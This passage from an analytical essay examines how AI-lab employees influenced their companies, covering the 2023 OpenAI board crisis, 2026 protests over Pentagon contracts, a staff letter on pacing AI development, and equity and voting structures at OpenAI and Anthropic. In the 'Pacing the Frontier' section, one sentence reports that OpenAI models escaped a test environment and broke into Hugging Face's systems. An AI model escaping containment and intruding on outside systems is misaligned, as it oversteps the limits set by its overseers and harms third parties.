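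The board made all this easier by explaining little. Employees complained in the letter that the directors had never given them a clear reason. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them in an internal memo that the dismissal had followed a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance. Nadella could not get specifics from the directors either, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Altman and Brockman, meanwhile, were free to give their own version. McCauley testified that the board had heard reports of the two men phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Her account is hearsay, but the directors were clearly losing the argument.

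Sutskever said in 2025 that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He blamed a rushed process and an inexperienced board. Toner blamed Murati, who had raised many of the concerns herself but did not tell her team so. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". A fuller explanation might not have won over the staff, but it could easily have divided them, because most had not seen the evidence that persuaded Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to vote against Altman.

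Some people signed because their colleagues had. According to Wccftech and Best of AI, Business Insider's sources said they felt pressure to sign. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has established how common the feeling was, but the circumstances make it plausible. Senior executives had signed early, so many employees would have had to refuse a request their own managers had endorsed. Once 500 people had signed, Altman's return looked more likely, and anyone who held out might soon be working for him again. Signing carried little risk by then, since nobody expected the company to punish 500 people.

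OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. They were in the middle of a tender offer, an organised sale that would let them turn some of their shares into cash by selling to investors. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the sale, which valued the company at $86 billion. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023), published the day the letter came out, reported that the offer was due to end in early December and that Thrive had not yet sent the money. Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, according to the South China Morning Post, and his absence could have put the sale at risk.

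The sale went ahead after Altman's return. Press reports in February 2024 put the resulting valuation at $80 billion or more.

Even employees who were not selling shares had a lot to lose. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, and equity packages were worth about $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary. One anonymous employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. One such remark is not enough to establish how the 747 signatories weighed the money.

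The timing of events separates these motives a little. Those who resigned on Friday put their own shares at risk, so the tender offer doesn't explain their decision well. The last 250 signatures are much weaker evidence of conviction than the first few hundred, because by then refusing was riskier than signing. For the people in between, loyalty, anger at the board and fear for their shares were all reasons to sign, and most probably never had to decide which mattered most. Having so many motives behind it made the demand unusually easy to organise around. It would have lost some signatories if it had cost employees money, and others if Altman had opposed it.

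The episode is also weak evidence that employees would act on behalf of people outside the company. Campbell's reason concerned the public, and others may have shared it, but the other known motives concerned the signatories' own leader, company, colleagues and pay.

### Whose victory it was

*OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) attributes the end of the crisis to the threat of a brain drain, and says Nadella forced the board to act by guaranteeing everyone a job. The order of events suggests that the investors could not have won so quickly without the employees. Investors pressed the directors all weekend and failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Shear against their wishes. The directors gave way only after the staff had threatened to leave.

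The employees might not have won without the investors. Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were all trying to reinstate Altman. Some investors were exploring legal action, and some were considering writing down their holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' letter. No other account confirms this, but the firms certainly wanted the letter to succeed.

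Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said publicly that he would work with Altman wherever Altman ended up, and he denied at the trial that he had demanded the reinstatement. But the South China Morning Post reported, citing people familiar with Microsoft's thinking, that the company was willing to see Altman return only if the existing board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance. Those conditions were close to the employees' demands.

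Microsoft also influenced who would replace the directors. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible board members with one another and with Altman, and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED. The two were Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, an investor who had sat on Amazon's board. At trial, Nadella testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and that OpenAI's board could have ignored him, according to GeekWire. The published messages contain no sign that ordinary employees had a say in these choices, though their threat had made the changes possible.

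So the controllers of OpenAI were divided. The directors had the votes, while Microsoft and the venture capital firms had the money, and the employees helped the investors defeat the directors. The employees' leaders were hardly ordinary workers, since Murati had been running the company that weekend and Altman was asking her when to send the letter.

It was still an achievement for employees with no legal authority to defeat directors who had full authority. Anyone who designs a lab's governance should take seriously that formal control is worth little if nobody will work for the people who hold it. But the result made OpenAI more acceptable to its investors. Hetzner describes Taylor and Summers as more investor-friendly than the directors they replaced, and Campbell testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. Employees also helped to remove a board that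 had been set up to restrain the lab, which matters to anyone who hopes that employees will restrain one themselves.

### If Microsoft had made no offer

OpenAI's researchers would have had good fallbacks even if Microsoft had stayed neutral and not promised them jobs in a new subsidiary. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned. He and Nadella were the most visible of the recruiters described in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). Mustafa Suleyman invited the researchers to join his start-up, Inflection, and Google and Musk's company xAI were other obvious destinations. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to state his support for the team publicly because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

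Her worry shows why the offer mattered, since these other jobs would have scattered the staff. Benioff's invitation was mainly for researchers, so a recruiter or an in-house lawyer would have had much less reason to sign. Each researcher would have been choosing a separate employer, with no assurance that the rest of the team would follow or that the new employer would replace the lost shares. The letter might have carried 300 names instead of 747. Even if those had been the 300 most important people at the company, some of the company would have remained for the board to run.

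Altman could have founded a new company instead, and the venture capital firms might have been willing to fund it, as Shontell suggested. Employees would again have had a place to go together, but it would have taken longer, because the company would have needed computing power and would have had no rights to OpenAI's models. They would have had to leave OpenAI first and trust that the money and chips would follow, and the tender offer might have lapsed while they waited.

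Without Microsoft's offer, the directors could have waited more easily. A nonprofit worried about one company racing ahead would have less to fear from staff scattering to different employers, and directors who could accept the end of OpenAI might even have welcomed it. But the board was already talking to Altman about a return over the weekend, before Nadella made his offer public. It had lost its president and its head of research in an afternoon and had good reason to expect more resignations. Altman might have returned even without Microsoft's help, probably after a longer negotiation and on terms that left more of the old board in place. This is a guess, and depends heavily on how many people would have resigned without a new employer already arranged.

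Employees would have been in a weaker position if Microsoft had sided with the board. Nadella's reasons for helping them were commercial. He testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors, and that he wanted to "hang on to the band". If keeping the directors had served Microsoft better, it could have declined to hire anyone who resigned and refused computing power to any company Altman founded. The venture capital firms could have let the tender offer lapse and blamed the signatories. Employees could still have gone to Google or Anthropic, so they would have kept some power. But they would have had to defy the investors funding their work, give up their shares, and leave without an employer they could all join together. We can't tell from those five days how many would have signed under those conditions.

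## Employee campaigns on military contracts and the pace of AI

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees wanted much the same thing as its investors. Lab employees had no such ally in several later campaigns, which are therefore a better guide to what employees can achieve alone. For each campaign, it matters most whether the company's controllers already agreed with the staff. If they did, even a very long list of signatures is poor evidence of bargaining power, because nobody had to give way.

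| Campaign | Demand | Signers | Threat to leave | Did the controllers already agree? | Response and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | Thousands | Yes, and several people resigned | No | Google let the contract lapse and renounced weapons work |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | None reported | In principle, but not at any price | Both companies signed agreements with the Pentagon; OpenAI then tightened its terms on surveillance |
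| Court brief for Anthropic, March 2026 | The court should side with Anthropic against a Pentagon blacklisting | More than 30 | None reported | OpenAI opposed the blacklisting; Google filed nothing | A judge later called the blacklisting illegal retaliation |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | Google should refuse classified military work | More than 580, later about 1,000 | None reported | No | Google signed |
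| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI development | 1,134 at launch | None | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies endorsed the letter, and their chief scientists later discussed common limits |

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help the military choose targets. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google's leaders first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it, as Nolan recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). They also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion contract the same year because of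 those principles, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who resigned over a later military deal.

The employees had won a costly concession from people who didn't want to make it. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the Pentagon still got its footage analysed (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The principles were also easy to undo. In February 2025, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance in an announcement that Demis Hassabis co-wrote.

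Google made a second campaign of this kind harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The former employee also thought that layoffs across the technology industry had weakened employees further.

### The Pentagon's demand and the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter

In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. A memo of 9 January gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept, according to Turner. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave it until 27 February to drop them.

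Legal experts told Nolan that "lawful" use could still amount to mass surveillance in practice, because US agencies can already buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles.

In "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter that appeared that week, Google and OpenAI employees asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes the letter as saying that this tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The letter was therefore an attempt to solve a coordination problem between the companies. If employees at both labs objected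 openly, it would be harder for either lab's leaders to argue that the other would do the work anyway.

Axios counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the Thursday evening. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The organisers verified signatures but let people sign without making their names public.

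Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI perhaps several thousand, so even 1,000 signatories were about half of one per cent of the combined workforce. By contrast, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The comparison is a little unfair because most of Alphabet's employees have nothing to do with frontier models, but that objection doesn't apply to OpenAI, and only about 50 of the first 450 signatories worked there.

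Other groups made related demands at about the same time. One called on executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and tell workers about the companies' contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

The employees who asked company leaders to keep refusing assumed that those leaders were already on their side, and to some extent they were. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions, and senior managers at Google DeepMind were telling Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. But it is easy for a company to support a restriction when no customer is insisting on its removal.

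### OpenAI's agreement

Anthropic refused to give way. The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", according to the extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearance help oversee their use. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is only as strict as the rules it refers to. However, OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it was signed, so the government couldn't loosen the restriction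 by changing them. The Intercept (2026) doubted the company's assurances and complained that OpenAI had given the public no proof of them.

Employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Nolan reports that Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March, OpenAI published additional wording that prohibits the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data. It also announced that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use its services. The two sides had reportedly not signed the revision by the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

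This was the clearest concession any lab made on military work in 2026, though it covered surveillance and did not change the wording on weapons. The employees were only partly responsible for it, because customers were also pressuring OpenAI.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the agreement. Kalinowski said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI lost a senior manager, but the resignation came after the company had made the deal.

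### The court brief for Anthropic

On 9 March, Anthropic sued to overturn its designation as a supply-chain risk. Hours later, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders to a lawsuit give the court their views. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. The most prominent signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

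Irpan (2026) emphasises in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that all of them signed in a personal capacity. Microsoft filed a brief in its own name, and Turner sent several memos unsuccessfully urging Google's lawyers to do the same. OpenAI's leaders had already told the government that they opposed the designation, so its employees were contradicting the Pentagon but not their own employer. Google's employees took more of a risk because their company had stayed silent.

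A judge later described the designation as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Turner. It is unclear from that remark whether the brief influenced the court. Anthropic had its own lawyers and a strong interest in winning, so the employees at most helped its case.

### How Turner tried to change Google's decision

Alex Turner's account of the next few months describes in unusual detail how internal pressure works, though it gives only one side and Turner is plainly angry with some of the people in it. He began his campaign in January 2026, after officers from the Department of Homeland Security had shot two people dead. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the parts of the department responsible. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies, he widened his campaign to military contracts.

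Turner decided against a conventional protest. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he thought sit-ins, strikes and even mass resignations would fail. He believed Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, because each team's work depends on a few people who are hard to replace. He thought he might need only ten such people, or perhaps one.

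He chose Dean, who helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models and had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also saw a weakness in larger coalitions, which was that management could offer the most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the rest would stop believing anyone else would leave, and would stay too. Microsoft's promise of jobs for everyone had solved that problem for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but nobody made Google's staff a similar offer.

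On 26 February, Turner posted a message in an internal Google DeepMind channel calling on the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google disliked employees organising through its large channels, so he contacted these people privately and asked them to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people in Google's AI and research teams signed within a day or two. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, they asked for limits like Anthropic's: no surveillance of American citizens and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner later regretted asking for protection only for Americans, because he had given up part of what he wanted before any negotiation.

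He also found several senior employees who signalled that they would back Dean in confronting Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to demand. It included contract language and a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could only advise and could delay a contract by at most ten days, but Google would have to tell its AI employees each year when it had overridden that advice. Turner reports that experts in military and surveillance law thought well of the proposal.

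The two men had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but warned that he wouldn't hear back for months. The senior staff never gave him an answer.

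Google's chief scientist had lunch with Turner and its chief executive answered his message, but Turner had no way to penalize the company for refusing. The policy staff faced no consequences for leaving his proposal unread. The plan depended on a threat that only Dean could make. Turner infers that Dean never made it, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least some binding restrictions. That is plausible but far from certain. Dean may have objected strongly in private and lost, or Google may have feared the government more than it feared his departure.

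### What Google signed

On Monday 27 April, Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Next Web reported that more than 580 employees had just signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. The number of signatures reached about 1,000 after Google signed the amendment, according to a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan.

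The contract says Google's models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. Legal experts told Nolan that these phrases impose no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. According to Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI, Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of the contract and other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

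Unlike Altman, Google's leaders did not apologise. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of suppliers. Google never announced the deal to its staff, and the anonymous researcher said that many of them didn't know about it. That would have made a larger protest harder to organise.

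Turner left on 9 June and was unemployed when he published *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026). He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. At the time, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of security for Google's Android software. By August, several employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

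Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and had already begun to question her role because of Google's contract with the Israeli military when Google announced its Pentagon deal. She stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human", as Biddle reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

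These resignations are better evidence than any petition that some lab employees will make sacrifices for outsiders. Turner and Liguori gave up well-paid jobs, and the people they worried about included foreigners who might never learn of the resignations. But the known cases are few and were months apart.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The software developer Simon Willison noted that the total had grown to 1,324 by early August.

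The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. Companies and countries might need more time, but competition discourages each of them from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

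The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that those he had talked to didn't want a pause but did want the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become able to build better ones, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". A letter making that demand would probably have attracted fewer signatures and less support from executives.

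Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement, as reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". In early June, nearly two months before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The week before the letter came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman was shaken by the incident and was already telling the White House that the industry might need to slow down.

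So at these two companies, the employees were asking for something the people in control already wanted. Critics have suggested that the letter was a cover for the labs' commercial interests, such as regulations that would burden smaller competitors. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, rejects this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* and vouches for the sincerity of the other signatories he knows. Even if both the employees and their companies were sincere, the letter would not show whether one can overrule the other.

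Employees may have helped shape their leaders' views before any of this became public. An executive who wants to keep researchers who are worried about AI has a reason to share their worries, or at least to express them. This kind of influence is real but very hard to measure from outside, and the letter should not be credited with it.

Much of what has followed came from the signatories' own companies. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking three things: how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. The company also planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

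In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how its models' "pretraining loss" had changed over time. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and promise not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures in reply on 4 December. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that any agreement would have to make up for the measure's drawbacks. Both men had signed the July letter. The limits they are discussing would be voluntary, and neither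 has yet committed his company to one.

It is unclear whether the US government will support the international effort that the signatories requested. In a September statement, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs themselves to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Why the military campaigns failed

One explanation is that the signatories of the 2026 letters never credibly threatened to leave. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, which explicitly threatened resignation. Google employees also threatened to resign in 2018, and some did. The letters of February and April 2026 seem to have contained no such threat, and managers could reasonably expect most signatories to stay.

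Employees who objected to the Pentagon's terms could look for work at Anthropic, which had refused those terms, was growing quickly and paid well. But Anthropic had not promised to hire everyone who left Google or OpenAI, so each person would have had to apply alone. Anyone who distrusted all the labs, as Liguori had come to, would have had to leave the industry.

The other explanation is that the government had more leverage over the labs than the employees did. Its treatment of Anthropic showed every other lab what a refusal could cost. In the earlier example using Nash's formula, dropping a military contract cost the company 5, and the employees could make up for it by accepting pay of 50 instead of 55. If the government also threatened the company's other business, so that refusing cost 30, the employees would have to accept 25, which is less than the 30 they could get elsewhere. A few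 might care enough to do that, but most would not.

Google had more to lose than most companies. In a memo to colleagues, Turner predicted that Google would give in because of its other government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. A refusal would have hurt Google much more than it hurt the Pentagon, which had good alternatives because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

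Yet the government's power can't explain everything. Anthropic's leaders refused and the company survived, although it suffered considerable harm. More tellingly, the Pentagon had agreed within days to OpenAI's extra wording on surveillance, and OpenAI had asked it to offer other labs the same terms. Google signed almost two months later without a comparable guarantee. It could probably have obtained one if its leaders had insisted, and a credible threat from a few important researchers might have made them insist. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, so it could turn down military work, at least when it could do so quietly.

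The government's power therefore seems to better explain why only Anthropic refused outright, and the lack of a threat by employees to leave seems to better explain why Google accepted such weak terms. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but he thinks Google could then have declined the contract. Nobody can be sure, because no large group of employees has yet threatened to leave a lab over a contract the government badly wanted.

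### Whether a losing campaign still has effects

Defenders of these campaigns could argue that even failed ones cause trouble that companies and governments remember the next time, and there is some evidence for this. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because its employees had forced it out of Maven eight years earlier, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. A former official told the newspaper that the court brief had added to their concerns that Google might agree to a deal and then back out again. Turner had recruited Dean and nearly half of the other Google DeepMind signatories, so he may well have contributed to the Pentagon's hesitation. Still, Google and the Pentagon reached an agreement within six weeks.

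Google's contract suggests that the protests at OpenAI did not help employees elsewhere by setting a minimum that later contracts had to meet. The anonymous Google DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was hoping people had moved on after the backlash against OpenAI and would accept such deals as normal. If so, the first lab to sign took most of the bad publicity, which let the next sign on worse terms with less trouble.

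Companies and governments can also learn how to prevent employee campaigns from stopping them. After Maven, Google closed the channels through which employees had organised, and in 2026 it signed a military contract without telling them. Officials who worried that Google would change its mind had good reason to want a contract that left it little control over how the military used its models. There is no direct evidence that they reasoned this way, but the contract's terms are consistent with it.

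The deal may have done Google some lasting damage as an employer. In August, insiders blamed low morale at Google DeepMind partly on a bitter fight over defence contracts, delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Dean left that month to found a company with three colleagues. He has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon, but it shows that he had an alternative to working at Google.

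All this harm came after Google had signed, when its leaders could no longer avoid it by refusing. They might have weighed it beforehand if they had known how many people would leave, and which ones. When employees resign one at a time, leaders get no such warning, and the company loses the people most likely to organise the next campaign.

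## Shares, contracts and ties to controllers

Employees at frontier AI companies receive much of their pay as equity (shares, or rights to shares or profits), so those who resign in protest, as Turner and Liguori did, give up more than a salary. Equity also gives employees a reason to want what the company's controllers want. Some labs have also used contracts to stop employees from criticising them. Both equity and these contracts affect whether employees would use their bargaining power.

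### How employee equity works

New employees usually receive a grant of shares that they earn by staying. The shares "vest", or become the employee's own, in instalments, typically over four years. For example, an engineer with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would keep $1.5 million and lose $2.5 million by leaving after 18 months. Companies usually make new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so an employee who leaves nearly always forfeits some unvested shares.

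Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they have no public market and the company can normally block a sale to an outsider. Employees instead wait for a tender offer, like the one under way at OpenAI when the board dismissed Altman. The company agrees on the price with investors and decides who may sell and how much.

When a company lists on a stock exchange, employees can eventually sell their shares without its help. They usually have to wait until a lock-up period ends, often after 180 days. Early shareholders agree not to sell during this period so that they don't flood the market. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), so a standard lock-up would last until about the middle of May 2027. Anthropic may have chosen different terms, since it was considering an unusual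 plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*.

### What employees hold at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. In October of that year, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so these employees seem to have kept more than a third of what they could have sold. According to press reports in early 2026, employees' stake in the company was about 26%, including shares reserved for future grants. OpenAI is still private, so its employees depend on tender offers to sell their shares.

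In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $600,000 on personnel for each person it employed by the end of September, though this figure doesn't separate shares from salaries. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was planning a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion.

The listing made those shares worth far more. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a charitable fund. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price of $83. Anyone who sold at the February valuation probably gave up more than half of what the shares would have fetched in November, which may make colleagues reluctant to sell early in future.

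Ordinary employees' share of Anthropic is harder to determine. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The seven co-founders have about 240 million shares each, or roughly 10% of the stock in total, and the charitable fund has 5%. The remaining 57% or so belongs to new public shareholders, other investors, and current and former employees. The employees' part must be well under half of the company, but even 5% would be worth about $70 billion, an average of $13 million for each of 5,300 people. Early employees presumably hold much more than that and recent recruits much less.

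Google DeepMind's staff, by contrast, receive shares in Alphabet, which has been public for two decades, so they can sell soon after vesting. A dispute at DeepMind would also have less effect on the share price because Alphabet has many other businesses.

### A claim on profits and a vote

Shares can give their holders a claim on profits, a vote, or both. Anthropic separates the two more thoroughly than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its listing document, describes five classes of stock.

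| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
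| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's co-founders decide every general vote through their Class F share, which carries no claim on profits. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no say in these votes. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote", and the same applies to employees who hold Class A shares, however many they own.

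The co-founders' company votes as a majority of its members choose, so any four of the seven can direct the 50.1%, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. The arrangement ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the company. Until then, the co-founders keep their votes even if they give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do.

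Benjamin Mann's position shows how sharply the structure separates controllers from employees. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder. But he isn't a member of the co-founders' company, so he has no part in its vote.

The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic created the Trust to ensure that the company balances profit against its public mission, and describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the listing, and the existing trustees choose new ones. Its power comes from electing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. It has no authority over strategy or daily management.

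Ordinary employees don't elect the trustees or, in practice, any of the directors. They had little more say before the listing. At that time, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that without their special share, the co-founders would have had only a limited voice among public shareholders. In that case, employees who voted together might have had a little influence.

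Class E shares may give employees a more useful power. Anthropic's phrase "certain limited matters" is vague, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) refers only to votes on "specified protections". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is more specific, concluding from the document that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Fortune reported in June that before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

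If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would need employees' agreement to overrule the Trust, though employees couldn't make the founders do anything. Employees would keep this legal veto even if the company no longer needed their labour, as long as it still employed them and didn't change the rule.

Employees might use this vote to protect the Trust from the founders, or to help the founders defeat the Trust, much as OpenAI's staff helped Altman defeat a board that was supposed to restrain him. They would face similar pressures, since their own managers would be asking for their votes and most of them would own shares whose price could depend on the result. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic observes that companies often pay directors in stock to align their incentives with stockholders' financial interests. Stock presumably has a similar effect on employees, whereas the trustees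 are supposed to have no financial stake.

The other two labs don't let employees choose directors either. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and Alphabet pays its staff in non-voting shares. So employees at all three have a claim on profits but almost no formal control. Their power still rests on threatening to stop working for their lab, and their shares affect how willing they are to do that.

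### What a protest could cost an employee with shares

If a protest cuts the share price by 10%, an employee with $10 million in company shares and a $500,000 salary loses $1 million, or two years' salary. This happens even if the company punishes no one. Even an employee who cares about the cause might therefore hesitate to make a demand that could frighten investors.

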